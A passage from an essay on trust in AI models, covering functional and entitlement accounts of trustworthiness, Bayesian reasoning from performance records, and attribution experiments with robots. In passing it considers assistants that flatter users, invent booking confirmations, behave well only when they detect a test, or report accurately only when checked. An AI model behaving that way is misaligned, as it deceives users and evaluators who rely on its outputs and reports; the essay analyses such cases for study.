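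Hawley could answer that a cancer detector has commitments because of the kind of thing it is, just as people take on further commitments when they enter a role. Simion and Kelp reply that particular products have design plans but the general kind "cancer detector" has none, so design cannot be the source of these commitments. They also reject Hawley's view that one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments. A self-driving car that never committed itself to taking anyone anywhere would break no commitments, but it would not be trustworthy.

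In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) answer several philosophers who have objected to this account. One of them, Dong-yong Choi, argues that having a function does not give a machine an obligation to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion reply that functions impose only conditional requirements. A satellite navigation device that nobody installs violates no obligation by guiding no one, because it only has to guide people when working normally in normal conditions. This reply explains when the requirement applies but not why it counts as an obligation. A landmine that fails to explode has not fulfilled its function, but it has wronged nobody. A function seems to provide a standard for judging a machine, which is weaker than the duty one friend has to another.

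J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the harder case of YouTube's recommendation system, which might be excellent at its function of keeping people watching and also spread conspiracy theories widely. Kelp and Simion's account seems to imply that this system is perfectly trustworthy. They accept that it would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a murder when the boss orders it. The reply is consistent, but it means that a machine can be trustworthy at something that harms the person using it, so users would still need to know whom its function serves.

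Nyrup suggests that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. This could give an AI tutor some of the obligations of a human tutor. Kelp and Simion object that factory machines also took over human roles, and that moral norms do not apply to factory machines.

General-purpose assistants raise a further problem for the functional account. The function of a cancer detector is fairly clear, but an assistant may remain in use for many reasons. Suppose its designers want accurate answers, but people mostly keep using it because it flatters them. If flattery explains why it still exists, flattery could be its etiological function and override the designers' aim. Simion and Kelp could say that flattery does not really benefit users, but they would then need a way other than popularity to decide what does.

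### Entitlement and designers' intentions

Nickel starts from how people react when machines fail. The owner of a car that won't start is often angry at the car. If the owner had only predicted that it would start, the failure should cause surprise or puzzlement instead. In Nickel's comparison, someone who bets on heads has no reason to be angry at the coin when it lands tails, but someone whose coin is not recognised by a vending machine is annoyed because coins are supposed to work in vending machines.

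Nickel concludes that people who trust a machine to do something think it is worth relying on and also feel entitled to its performance. Feeling entitled goes beyond predicting that the machine will perform, but it doesn't mean claiming a right against any person. A sceptic could say that anger at machines is a habit people would disown after a moment's thought. Nickel aims only to show that the attitude exists and makes sense of what people do, so the account gives better evidence that people trust machines than that machines deserve that trust.

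Lee and See's idea that automation embodies its designers' intentions also avoids attributing a mind to a machine, but designers often fail to get what they intended. Simion and Kelp mention the Museum of Failed Inventions, which is full of things that never did what their inventors intended. A language model's behaviour may differ widely from what its developers intended, because they shape it through training rather than by writing a rule for each situation. In Lee and See's defence, purpose is only one of their three bases for trust, and a user can compare what the designers intended with what the machine does.

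### Trust in an agent without a mind

Of these accounts, Baier's leaves the least room for trust in a mindless machine, because it requires goodwill, which only something with a mind can have. Jones's leaves some room if responding to someone's trust counts as being moved by it, as with the assistant that takes extra care over a letter to a court. Ryan would object that nothing matters to such an assistant. Hawley's account would need some source for a machine's commitments other than its design.

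On Nickel's account, people can directly trust a machine that has no mind, but only to do a particular thing, such as start. Simion and Kelp also explain what makes a machine trustworthy when no task is named. Its disposition to do what it should must be strong enough across a range of tasks, and the context determines both the range and how strong the disposition must be. A lawyer and a travel agent could therefore both be right when they disagree about whether the same assistant is trustworthy, because they have different tasks in mind.

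This comes closest to trusting the agent itself without assuming that it has a mind. The user attributes a lasting property to the assistant, expects it to show in new requests, and judges the results by the assistant's purpose. Lee and See's idea of trust based on process also fits this description, since a user can consider a machine careful or consistent without supposing that it feels anything. Whether AI models have such stable dispositions has to be tested.

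### Model, character, product or company

A chatbot's name can refer to several things. The model is the trained network that turns text into replies. Its character is the set of tendencies it acquired in training, such as admitting doubt or flattering people. The product is what the user opens, and combines the model with the company's standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search. The name can also refer to the company itself. If the chatbot invents a booking reference, the cause might be the model's tendency to fill gaps, a faulty connection to the airline's website or the company's decision to use a cheaper model at busy times. The user sees only the wrong reference and may blame any of these.

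For Ryan, only the company and the people in it can be trusted. Buyers on eBay rely on its website and algorithms, but trust the company to protect them from fraud. Nickel argues that trust in a company cannot replace trust in what it makes. A driver who turns the key relies on the car's ignition to fire, but does not trust Honda's employees to make it fire, because they do not do so on that occasion. Nickel's *Trust in engineering* describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the things that others rely on directly.

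A chatbot is less separate from its maker than a car is. The company usually runs the model on computers it controls and can change the model between one question and the next. The user therefore relies on the model to give good answers and on the company to keep providing a suitable model.

Fei Song, in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), proposes that people trust the whole network of technology and people, provided the technology is reliable and the people are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. Their objection also applies to chatbots, since a company with honest staff and a reliable model could still have a complaints process that fails customers who don't write good English.

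### When the model changes under the same name

Suppose the company behind the translation assistant replaces its model overnight without telling anyone. The next morning the assistant has the same name, the same screen and a list of the user's old conversations. The user remembers that it translated thirty letters correctly and sends the thirty-first without checking it, even though the new model translated none of those thirty.

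This decision assumes that the thirty letters show a disposition to translate well, and that something with the same disposition will write the next letter. The first assumption may still be true of the old model, but the user no longer has any reason to accept the second. The new model may be better on average because it is better at programming, and still be worse for this user because it is worse at formal Portuguese.

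How useful the old record is depends on whether the user trusted the model, the assistant's character, or the product. If the user trusted the model, the record describes one they no longer have. If they trusted the character, the record remains useful provided the company succeeded in giving the new model the same tendencies. If they trusted the product, they are like a regular customer at a restaurant with a new cook. The name and the menu are the same, but past meals are good evidence about future ones only if the owner chose the new cook well.

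The thirty letters also give little evidence about how well the company replaces its models, because it did not replace one during that time. Another user may have sent three hundred letters while the company used four models in turn. That user has seen only three replacements, and those are the direct evidence about how the next one will go.

On the functional account, the new model should still translate accurately, because that is what the assistant is for. If it mistranslates the thirty-first letter, the user can fairly complain that the assistant did not do its job, but the user had less reason than before to expect an accurate translation.

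Nickel recommends two kinds of evidence that depend less on a particular model. One is evidence that the maker will suffer if the product fails, for example through fines or lost business. The other is evidence that independent bodies committed to the user's interests have staked their reputations on the product. Nickel imagines someone who trusts a social network with private details only because friends have had no problems there. That person may stop trusting the site when a friend reports a leak, even if the leak was the friend's own fault. Someone who also knows that an independent body checks the site's privacy has a reason to reconsider before leaving.

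Much of this evidence would still apply after the company changed the model, because it concerns the company's incentives. A certificate for the old model, however, may not cover the new one. Nickel also holds that makers must not give users evidence that could mislead them. By that standard, a company that replaces a model should announce the date, so that users know when to start checking their letters again.

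## What does a record of performance justify believing about a system?

If an AI assistant has produced thirty correct translations, its next one is more likely to be correct, and the record may also be evidence about how well it would book a trip. Researchers can use probability theory to calculate how much the record should change each expectation, once they state their assumptions about the system. They can then compare people's judgments with the results.

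### One task, many attempts

Suppose a system succeeds at a task with a fixed but unknown probability, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. A user can express an opinion about this probability as a Beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers fix its shape, and they work like a tally of imaginary past results. Beta(2,2), for example, stands for two successes and two failures. To learn from real results, the user adds them to the tally, so Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f) after s successes and f failures. The expected success rate, which is also the probability that the next attempt succeeds, is then

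(a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

In the Beta-binomial model, a user who starts from Beta(2,2) expects the system to succeed half the time. After 18 successes in 20 attempts, the user expects a success rate of 20/24, or 0.83. Another failure would lower this to 20/25, or 0.80, while another success would raise it only to 21/25, or 0.84. The failure has a larger effect because the user already expected a success. Reacting more strongly to a failure than to a success is therefore not, by itself, evidence of prejudice against machines.

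The larger the starting tally, the more slowly the opinion moves. A user who starts from Beta(20,20) also expects 50%, but after the same 20 attempts expects only 38/60, or 63%. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses the model as a benchmark for people's beliefs about AI and describes the size of the starting tally as a measure of "stickiness".

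*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the same model for testing AI systems on small sets of questions. The usual formula for an error bar gives a width of zero when every answer is correct, which would imply that an assistant with thirty good letters out of thirty never makes mistakes. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the formula's intervals contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. With Beta(1,1), which treats all success rates as equally likely at the start, thirty correct letters give an expected rate of 31/32, or 97%, and a 95% probability that the true rate is above 91%.

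A rate of 91% may be fine for letters but not for payments. A clean record proves little about rare failures. If a system fails with probability p on each attempt, the probability of n attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 300 attempts, this equals 5% when p is 0.99%, and less when p is higher. So 300 attempts without a failure still leave a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. This bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 10% for thirty letters.

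*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, uses this approximation to plan its tests and needs a few hundred runs in each condition to claim that an agent does damage less than 1% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the exact minimum at 299. The user's starting opinion still matters after this many runs. A user who began with Beta(2,2), which includes two imaginary failures, would have an upper bound of about 1.6% after 300 successes.

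The choice of prior, the opinion held before testing, matters more once real failures occur. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) compares a Beta prior with a more cautious method, in which assessors state only the few things they are sure of and then adopt the least favourable prior that fits. After a small number of failures, cautious assessors need roughly ten times as many tests to reach the same confidence. For some starting beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure. Much of the Beta-binomial model's precision therefore comes from the shape of the prior, which the user may have had no particular reason to choose.

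Attempts may also not be independent. Thirty letters to one customer about one invoice are closer to a single trial than to thirty. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), assessors who start with weak evidence and allow for dependence between tests can lose confidence as successes accumulate, because on the most cautious view a long run without failures suggests a system that is not quite good enough. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes cases in which doubts about independence hardly change the conclusion. Which result applies depends on what the assessors knew before testing.

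### Easy failures and hard successes

The Beta-binomial model gives every success the same weight, but correctly translating a contract is stronger evidence of ability than correctly translating "Thank you for your letter."

In a simple example, an agent is either able or weak. An able agent passes 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak agent passes 80% and 10%. The likelihood ratio measures how much a result favours one hypothesis over the other. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, and the further it is from 1, the more diagnostic the result. A weak agent fails 20% of easy tasks and an able one fails 2%, so failing an easy task favours "weak" by 10 to 1. Multiplying the odds before the result by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who started with even odds now has odds of 10 to 1 that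 the agent is weak, a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

| Result | Probability if able | Probability if weak | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the agent is able, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes an easy task | 98% | 80% | 1.2 for able | 55% |
| Fails an easy task | 2% | 20% | 10 for weak | 9% |
| Passes a hard task | 50% | 10% | 5 for able | 83% |
| Fails a hard task | 50% | 90% | 1.8 for weak | 36% |

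Each easy success is only weak evidence that a system is "able", but the evidence adds up. About eight easy successes support that conclusion as strongly as one hard success does, and eleven or twelve easy successes cancel one easy failure.

The user draws a conclusion about the agent from a result, then uses it to predict how the agent will do on tasks of another kind. Before any results, the user expects the agent to pass a hard task 30% of the time, halfway between 50% and 10%. This expectation rises to 43% if the agent passes one hard task and falls to 24% if it fails one. Failing one easy task lowers it further, to 14%.

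Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, state the general conditions for this pattern. In their Ability Model, every agent has a single level of ability and every task a single level of difficulty. An agent is more likely to succeed when its ability is higher or the task is easier. Success on a hard task is then the best evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is the best evidence of low ability. Standardised school tests rely on item response theory, a family of statistical models that meet these conditions.

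Failing an easy problem is more diagnostic of an agent's ability than failing a hard one only if the problem is easy for that agent. In 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, and its failure rate was about the same on problems most people solve as on problems most people get wrong. For a system like that, failing a problem that people find easy is no more diagnostic than failing any other.

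The rarity of a failure also matters, because ordinary testing can give good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur considers a model tested with 520 prompts whose rate of harmful output is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean record favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Even a record with one failure favours it by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would typically have produced five. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1, and one failure favours the higher one by about 1.5 to 1.

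A test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. If a procedure provokes harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, withstanding it once favours a model being safe by 9 to 1. Kaur calculates that a model would have to answer about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harmful output for the same evidence, if unsafe models produce such output on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%. If the procedure provokes harmful output from 90% of both safe and unsafe models, withstanding it is no evidence of safety.

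### Carrying a record to a new task

An agent with a single level of ability would rank the same against other agents at everything. Real systems are better at some things than others, so a more realistic model divides a system's success rate at a task into three parts:

success rate = average of all systems at the task + general part + task-specific part

The general part is the same for every task a system does but differs between systems. The task-specific part varies from task to task, and knowing it for one task gives no information about another. Let G be the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the general part and T the variance of the task-specific part.

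The two parts are independent, so systems' success rates at translation have a variance of G + T. Their rates at translation and at booking share only the general part, so the covariance of the two rates, which measures how far they vary together, is G. The best straight-line prediction of one quantity from another uses a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Here this slope is

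carry-over = G / (G + T)

If a system beats the average by ten points at translation, the best estimate is that it will beat the average at booking by a fraction of those ten points. The justified fraction, or carry-over, is the share of the variance in performance that comes from the general part, which the tasks share. It is zero only if the general part contributes no variance, which would make the tasks unrelated.

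Suppose assistants succeed 70% of the time on average at both translation and booking. The standard deviation is 6 percentage points for their general parts and 8 for their task-specific parts, so the variances G and T are 36 and 64, and the carry-over is 0.36. Before seeing any letters, the user's estimate of the success rate for translation has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which fits Beta(14,6). Thirty correct letters turn this into Beta(44,6) and raise the expected success rate for translation from 70% to 88%. The expected rate for booking rises by 36% of those 18 points, to about 76%. In this example, thirty good letters gave the user who handed over a credit card number only a little reason to be more confident about booking.

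A greater variety of jobs would help more than additional letters. Even if a million correct letters convinced the user that the assistant never mistranslates, the expected success rate for booking would rise only to about 81%. If the same thirty successes were spread evenly across ten kinds of job, the expected rate for an eleventh kind would already be about 80%, because strengths and weaknesses at particular jobs tend to cancel out.

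Biswas and colleagues measured how far users carry beliefs about a system from one task to another. They expected rational users to reset their beliefs at each new task, since the performance of a general-purpose system can vary so much. In the two-level model, variation between tasks reduces the carry-over but does not remove it. A complete reset is right only if good performance at one task is no guide to performance at the other. That could be true in an experiment, where the researchers can choose a separate success rate for each task, but a participant would need to know how they chose the rates to justify a complete reset.

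Evaluators of AI systems already use models with this structure. In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026), every result updates an estimate of the system's average success rate and of how much that rate varies between tasks, while results on each task also update the estimate for that task. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shares information between tasks so that a task with only 200 questions does not make the overall estimate too unstable. Bowyer and colleagues describe a version in which a number d controls how closely a system's success rates at different tasks cluster around its overall rate. If all overall rates start out equally likely, the carry-over in their model is (d + 1)/(d + 3), which is one half when d is 1 and five sixths when d is 9.

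Studies of actual AI models have found that the general part is large. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 language models on ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong general factor across more than 4,000 open models, along with further factors for particular benchmarks. The first two results would justify carrying over about two thirds to three quarters of a difference in performance, roughly twice as much as in the invented example.

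A user should probably carry over less than that. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises strongly with a model's size, and their data include small and large models. Someone choosing between the leading assistants of a single year is comparing systems much closer in general ability. If the general parts in the example typically differed by 3 points instead of 6, the carry-over would fall from 0.36 to 0.12.

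The average also hides large differences between pairs of tasks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on six major benchmarks all correlate positively, but the correlation between HumanEval, which tests programming, and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, is only 0.04. Some of these correlations rest on as few as five models, so the exact figure means little. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that performance carries over equally between every pair of tasks. Hardy and colleagues also found that some training that made models better at following instructions was associated with weaker results on a benchmark of informal reasoning, after they controlled for general ability.

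### What the inference takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones. An able agent from the earlier example succeeds 93% of the time if nine in ten of its tasks are easy, but only 74% if half are hard. A user who moves from routine letters to legal correspondence may see a similar drop even though the assistant has not changed.

They also assume that the recorded cases are a fair sample of what the system does. The record will probably contain too many mistakes if a bilingual colleague checks only the letters that look odd, and it will contain too few if the maker publishes only the assistant's best translations. Collecting more letters in the same way makes the user more confident in the wrong figure.

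A record is also less informative if the system may have changed. Suppose the user thinks there is a one in five chance that the company replaced the model overnight with one whose abilities are unrelated to the old one's. If the expected success rate for the next letter is 88% with the old model and 70% with a replacement, the overall expected rate is about 84% (0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 70%).

### How relying on a system shapes its record

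Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People who distrust a system are unlikely to use it, and if they don't use it, they learn little that could change their minds.

Suppose many users try an assistant that answers correctly 80% of the time. Each starts with a Beta(2,2) prior for its success rate, updates correctly, and keeps using the assistant as long as the expected success rate is at least 50%. The expected rate drops below 50% as soon as failures outnumber successes. One user in five stops after the first answer. Others stop after a success followed by two failures, or later. Each user's chance of ever stopping is the failure rate divided by the success rate, 0.2/0.8, or one in four.

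So a quarter of the users eventually abandon an assistant that is right 80% of the time. When they stop, they expect it to be right between 40% and 50% of the time, and they see nothing afterwards that could correct that estimate. The other users keep collecting evidence, and their estimates approach 80%. None of the users has reasoned badly, but the average of their final estimates will be lower than the assistant's actual accuracy.

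Trust can also make a record look too good. Lee and See point out that people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of its answers right and the user checks one in five at random. The user will find mistakes in about 2% of all answers, and will estimate a success rate of 98% if they count every unchecked answer as correct. They would get an unbiased estimate of 90% by counting only the checked answers, though from a fifth as many answers.

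People can observe some systems without relying on them. When a display marks possible targets on an image, an operator can check the marks against the raw image without acting on them. But an operator who controls a pump by hand cannot see what the automatic controller would have done. The same problem arises when people choose which tasks to give a system. In a model by Dreyfuss and Raux, a firm assigns two kinds of work to people or to AI, and learns how well the AI performs only on the work the AI is given. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant only for translations will build a long record that includes no travel bookings. Lee and See mention that people can accept worse results for a while to find out how a system behaves. The user could ask the assistant to plan a trip but not pay for it, and then check the plan.

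### Different mechanisms with the same record

Two agents can have the same success rate but fail in different ways. One might always fail the same twenty tasks out of a hundred, while the other fails any task one time in five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy alone cannot distinguish them, and suggest repeating each task and measuring how consistent the results are. On their scale, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.36. A user can learn not to give the first agent those twenty tasks, but has to check everything the second one does.

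Repetition works here because the two agents behave differently on tasks the user already has. It would not help the user distinguish between two translators that behave identically on every business letter, even if one has learned how Portuguese works and the other has stored thousands of common phrases. Either one would certainly translate all thirty letters correctly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the user's odds stay the same. On a letter about an unusual inheritance, the first translator succeeds 90% of the time and the second 20%. A user who started with even odds should expect a 55% chance of success, although neither translator succeeds at that rate.

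The problem remains even with a varied record. Hardy and colleagues show that two models can score the same on every benchmark and still have different underlying abilities. Kaur requires evidence that a model passes a safety test because of some lasting property rather than because it has learned to pass. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would fail this requirement in an extreme way. To tell the two translators apart, the user would need a letter unlike the first thirty or some knowledge of how each translator works.

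## How do people get from what a machine does to what it is like?

When an assistant mistranslates a letter, users are more likely to ask why it happened than to calculate how much the mistake should change their expectations. A user who blames a badly scanned page will expect the next letter to be fine, while one who blames a careless assistant may also start to worry about the trip to Lisbon. Psychologists call these explanations attributions. They developed theories of attribution by studying how people explain one another's behaviour, and researchers have since tested those theories on robots and other machines.

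### Inferring a trait from an act

Attribution theories divide the causes of behaviour into those inside a person and those in the situation. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare people to balloons. A balloon that rises in still air probably contains helium, but on a windy day the wind may have lifted it.

In 1965, Edward Jones and Keith Davis published the first systematic model of how people infer traits from acts. In their model, observers compare what someone did with what that person could have done instead, and look for results that only the chosen act would bring. Suppose a travel assistant can book either of two flights with the same price and times, but only one pays a commission to the assistant's maker. If the assistant picks that flight, the commission is the only visible reason, so the choice is some evidence that the assistant favours flights that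 pay commission. If that flight were also cheaper and shorter, the choice would be much weaker evidence. Users can rarely apply this reasoning to a real assistant because they don't see the flights it rejected.

Harold Kelley's test, published in 1967, is easier to apply to a program that makes mistakes. Suppose a British exporter writes that the firm would like to "table" a customer's offer, meaning to put it up for discussion. The assistant's Portuguese translation says the firm wants to postpone the offer, which is what "table" means in American English. Horstmann and Krämer explain in *The fundamental attribution error in human-robot interaction* (2022) that Kelley's test uses three kinds of information. Consensus is whether others respond to the same thing in the same way, so the exporter could give the sentence to other translation programs. Consistency is whether the assistant repeats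 the mistake on other occasions. Distinctiveness is whether it mistranslates only this sentence.

| Do other programs make the mistake? | Does the assistant repeat it on other days? | Does it also get other sentences wrong? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The assistant |
| Yes | Yes | No | The sentence, which is ambiguous |
| Yes | No | Yes | The circumstances, such as a corrupted file |

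Kelley's test is harder to apply to chatbots because many of them vary their answers at random. If the assistant misreads "table" one time in five, the mistake looks inconsistent, so someone applying the test would attribute it to the circumstances. But a one-in-five chance of misreading the word may be a lasting property of the assistant. The exporter would have to repeat the request many times to find out, and most users see only one translation.

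### When the situation explains the act

Kelley also held that people should hesitate to attribute an act to one cause when another plausible cause is present, but they often don't. In 1967, Jones and Victor Harris showed students essays for or against Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen the side, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Even students who knew about the coach thought the writer agreed with the essay to some degree, though they inferred this much less strongly than when the writer had a choice. This is the correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a lasting trait from behaviour that the situation fully explains. Many writers call it the fundamental attribution error, although that term also covers a broader tendency to underestimate the influence of situations.

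Psychologists disagree about the cause. Jones suggested that observers start from the act and then adjust too little for the pressures on the person (described in Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022). Gilbert and Malone think that several processes produce the same result. Observers may not notice the situation, or may underestimate its force. Knowing the situation can also change how they see the act, as when someone who knows that a company told its chatbot to be cheerful finds an ordinary reply cheerful. Observers may also infer the trait automatically and lack the time or attention to correct the inference.

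People seem especially likely to overlook the situation with chatbots, because they usually can't see the instructions a company has given them. An airline's chatbot that never mentions cheaper rivals may seem evasive, even if any other model would do the same under those instructions.

### Robots with assigned opinions

People explain robots' behaviour largely as they explain other people's. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (2017), participants rated how plausible seven kinds of cause were, and their ratings for a human and a humanoid robot were similar in 46 of 58 comparisons. Most of the differences concerned goals and dispositions, the causes that matter most for trust in the agent.

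In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) adapted the essay experiment. They analysed answers from 231 American adults, who each watched a one-minute video of a speech for or against legalising medical marijuana. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, and participants read that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants then rated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

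| Speaker | Average rating after a speech for | Average rating after a speech against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, own choice | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human, assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot, own choice | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot, assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

Participants inferred that the speaker's beliefs matched the speech whether or not the speaker had a choice, and they did so more strongly for the robot. The content of the speech had a partial eta squared of 0.58 for the robot and 0.21 for the human. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings associated with one factor, after setting aside what the other factors explain. Participants were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than about the human's.

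They may not have made a mistake. Unlike a person arguing for something they don't believe, Pepper has no private opinion for its speech to misrepresent. Edwards and Edwards suggest that people may treat a robot's programming as both its situation and its character, so knowing that it had to say something strengthens their inference about its character.

Participants' knowledge of public opinion could also explain much of the result. About 91% of Americans supported legalising marijuana for medical use, so participants had good reason to doubt that a human speaker really opposed it, but they had no comparable information about robots. This would explain why ratings of the human and the robot differed mainly after the unpopular speech.

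Participants did take some account of the assignment. On a scale of general impressions from 1 to 7, the robot scored 3.9 when it had chosen the unpopular position and 4.7 when it had been assigned it. The human's scores did not differ significantly between chosen and assigned positions.

Horstmann and Krämer studied how people respond when a robot, Pepper, insults them. Their 394 online participants believed they were talking to Pepper live, but they were watching recordings. After a short film about soil, Pepper asked ten difficult questions and commented on the answers after every two. It either praised the participant or made remarks such as "I am impressed by how bad you are at this." Half the participants read that Pepper composed its comments freely, and the other half read that a programmer had set them in advance.

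Participants rated the insulting robot as far less sociable (partial eta squared 0.62), and the explanation about the programmer did not significantly change this effect. Yet they understood the explanation. They held the robot, Pepper, less responsible for comments that a programmer had fixed in advance (partial eta squared 0.09), though on average they held it only slightly responsible in either case.

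Horstmann and Krämer interpret this as a sign of the fundamental attribution error. But the scale included words such as "cold" and "warm", which can describe behaviour without explaining it. For example, a recorded phone message that insults callers is rude regardless of who wrote it, and will still be rude the next time it plays. A clearer test would be to ask participants how Pepper would behave with a different program. Those who still expected insults would have wrongly attributed the rudeness to the robot itself rather than to its program.

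People also infer traits that a machine has shown no sign of. *Selfhood-attribution in a social context* (2025) used small robots that looked like vehicles. In the first of its three experiments, participants who saw a robot respond to social cues rated it higher than the other robot on learning, sharing attention and helping, although the researchers had not varied any of these traits. Participants considered the other robot more efficient, so they were not simply rating the socially responsive one higher on everything. Someone who finds a chatbot attentive may likewise conclude that it learns from its mistakes, without having seen it do so.

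### Credit for the user's own decisions

A user's judgment of a machine can also reflect the user's own success. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two experiments in which people searched potentially dangerous buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and advised whether to wear protective gear. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, but putting it on took time. The advice was scripted, so people with the same version of the robot got the same advice, and their results differed only because of their own choices.

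After allowing for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice, Gurney and colleagues found that people who had made more correct decisions rated the robot as more benevolent. The benevolence scale included the statement "The robot is concerned about my welfare." In the first experiment, with 199 participants, a person who was right 90% of the time rated the robot an estimated 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than one who was right 70% of the time. In the second, with 159 participants, the estimated difference was 0.9 points.

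The results for other traits were weaker. Correct decisions predicted ratings of integrity only in the first experiment and ratings of ability only in the second. Adding participants' decisions to the statistical model of ability ratings in the second experiment did not significantly improve it. Only 78 people had completed the questions about ability in the first experiment.

Gurney and colleagues think that people who did well felt good about the mission and gave the robot some of the credit. This is plausible, but the data are only correlational, and participants who paid close attention to the robot's explanations might have both made better decisions and formed a better opinion of it. Whatever the cause, two people can see the same behaviour from a system and judge its character differently.

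### What one success or one lie reveals

In 1979, Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer argued that people use opposite rules to infer ability and honesty from a person's acts. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues explain the rule for ability in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). People assume that a skilled person may perform well or badly, depending on motivation and circumstances, but that an unskilled person cannot perform well. A single success is therefore good evidence of skill, while a single failure is poor evidence of its absence. In the terms of the previous section, the likelihood ratio is larger for the success.

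By contrast, people judging honesty give more weight to bad behavior than to good. They assume that honest people won't cheat even when they would benefit, while dishonest people behave honestly if someone is watching or if it suits them. One theft is therefore enough for them to consider someone a thief, but returning one lost wallet is only weak evidence of honesty.

The rule for honesty seems to depend on how serious the behaviour is. In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly*, Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues (2017) asked people in Italy and the United States how likely someone with a moderate trait was to act out of character. Participants thought a fair person was more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person was to act fairly. If people expect fair individuals to have lapses, a small lapse should not count heavily against anyone. In earlier research that Rusconi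 and colleagues review, very bad acts outweighed very good ones in judgments of character, but minor offences such as pushing into a queue did not.

Reeder and Brewer's rule for ability relies on effort, but if a calculator gives the wrong answer, nobody thinks it could have done better by trying. A failure should therefore count more heavily against a machine than against a person. However, machines also fail for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as a website that doesn't load or a user who pastes in half a letter. Some AI models can use more or less computation on a question, and a company may choose a low setting to save money. A mistake at that setting is much like a person failing through lack of effort, since the model might have succeeded with more computation.

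Success can also be weaker evidence of ability for a machine than for a person. Someone who solves a difficult equation in an exam probably understands it, but when an AI model solves one, the solution may have been in its training data. The asymmetry for ability is therefore smaller for machines, because their failures can reveal more than a person's and their successes can reveal less.

The rule for honesty is hard to apply because users may not know whether a false statement was a lie. An assistant that reports a confirmation number for a trip it never booked may have misread a page or made the number up. A user who calls this a lie may decide, as they would about a person, that the assistant is a liar. But that conclusion assumes an honest agent never lies, whatever the temptation. An assistant might invent numbers once in ten bookings or once in ten thousand, and a single invented number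 doesn't show which. The other half of the rule, that honest behavior doesn't prove honesty, fits machines better, since an assistant that reports accurately when someone checks may not do so when nobody does.

### Do people separate competence from character?

Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman developed a questionnaire to measure trust in people, robots and animals. *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (HRI Scale Database, 2024) reproduces the first version, which has 16 items in four groups. Two groups, reliability (with items such as "predictable") and capability (such as "skilled"), measure performance trust. The other two, sincerity (such as "candid") and ethics (such as "principled"), measure moral trust. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a later version with five groups, in which moral trust covers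 ethics, transparency and benevolence.

*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) reports an experiment on whether the groups respond to different evidence. Each of 759 adults read about a robot in a job, such as an airport security officer that selects travellers for searches, and rated it on the 16 items. They then read that its behaviour had changed after a month, and rated it again. Some read that the robot now completed its task four times out of ten instead of seven, and others that it had started to disregard the airport's procedures.

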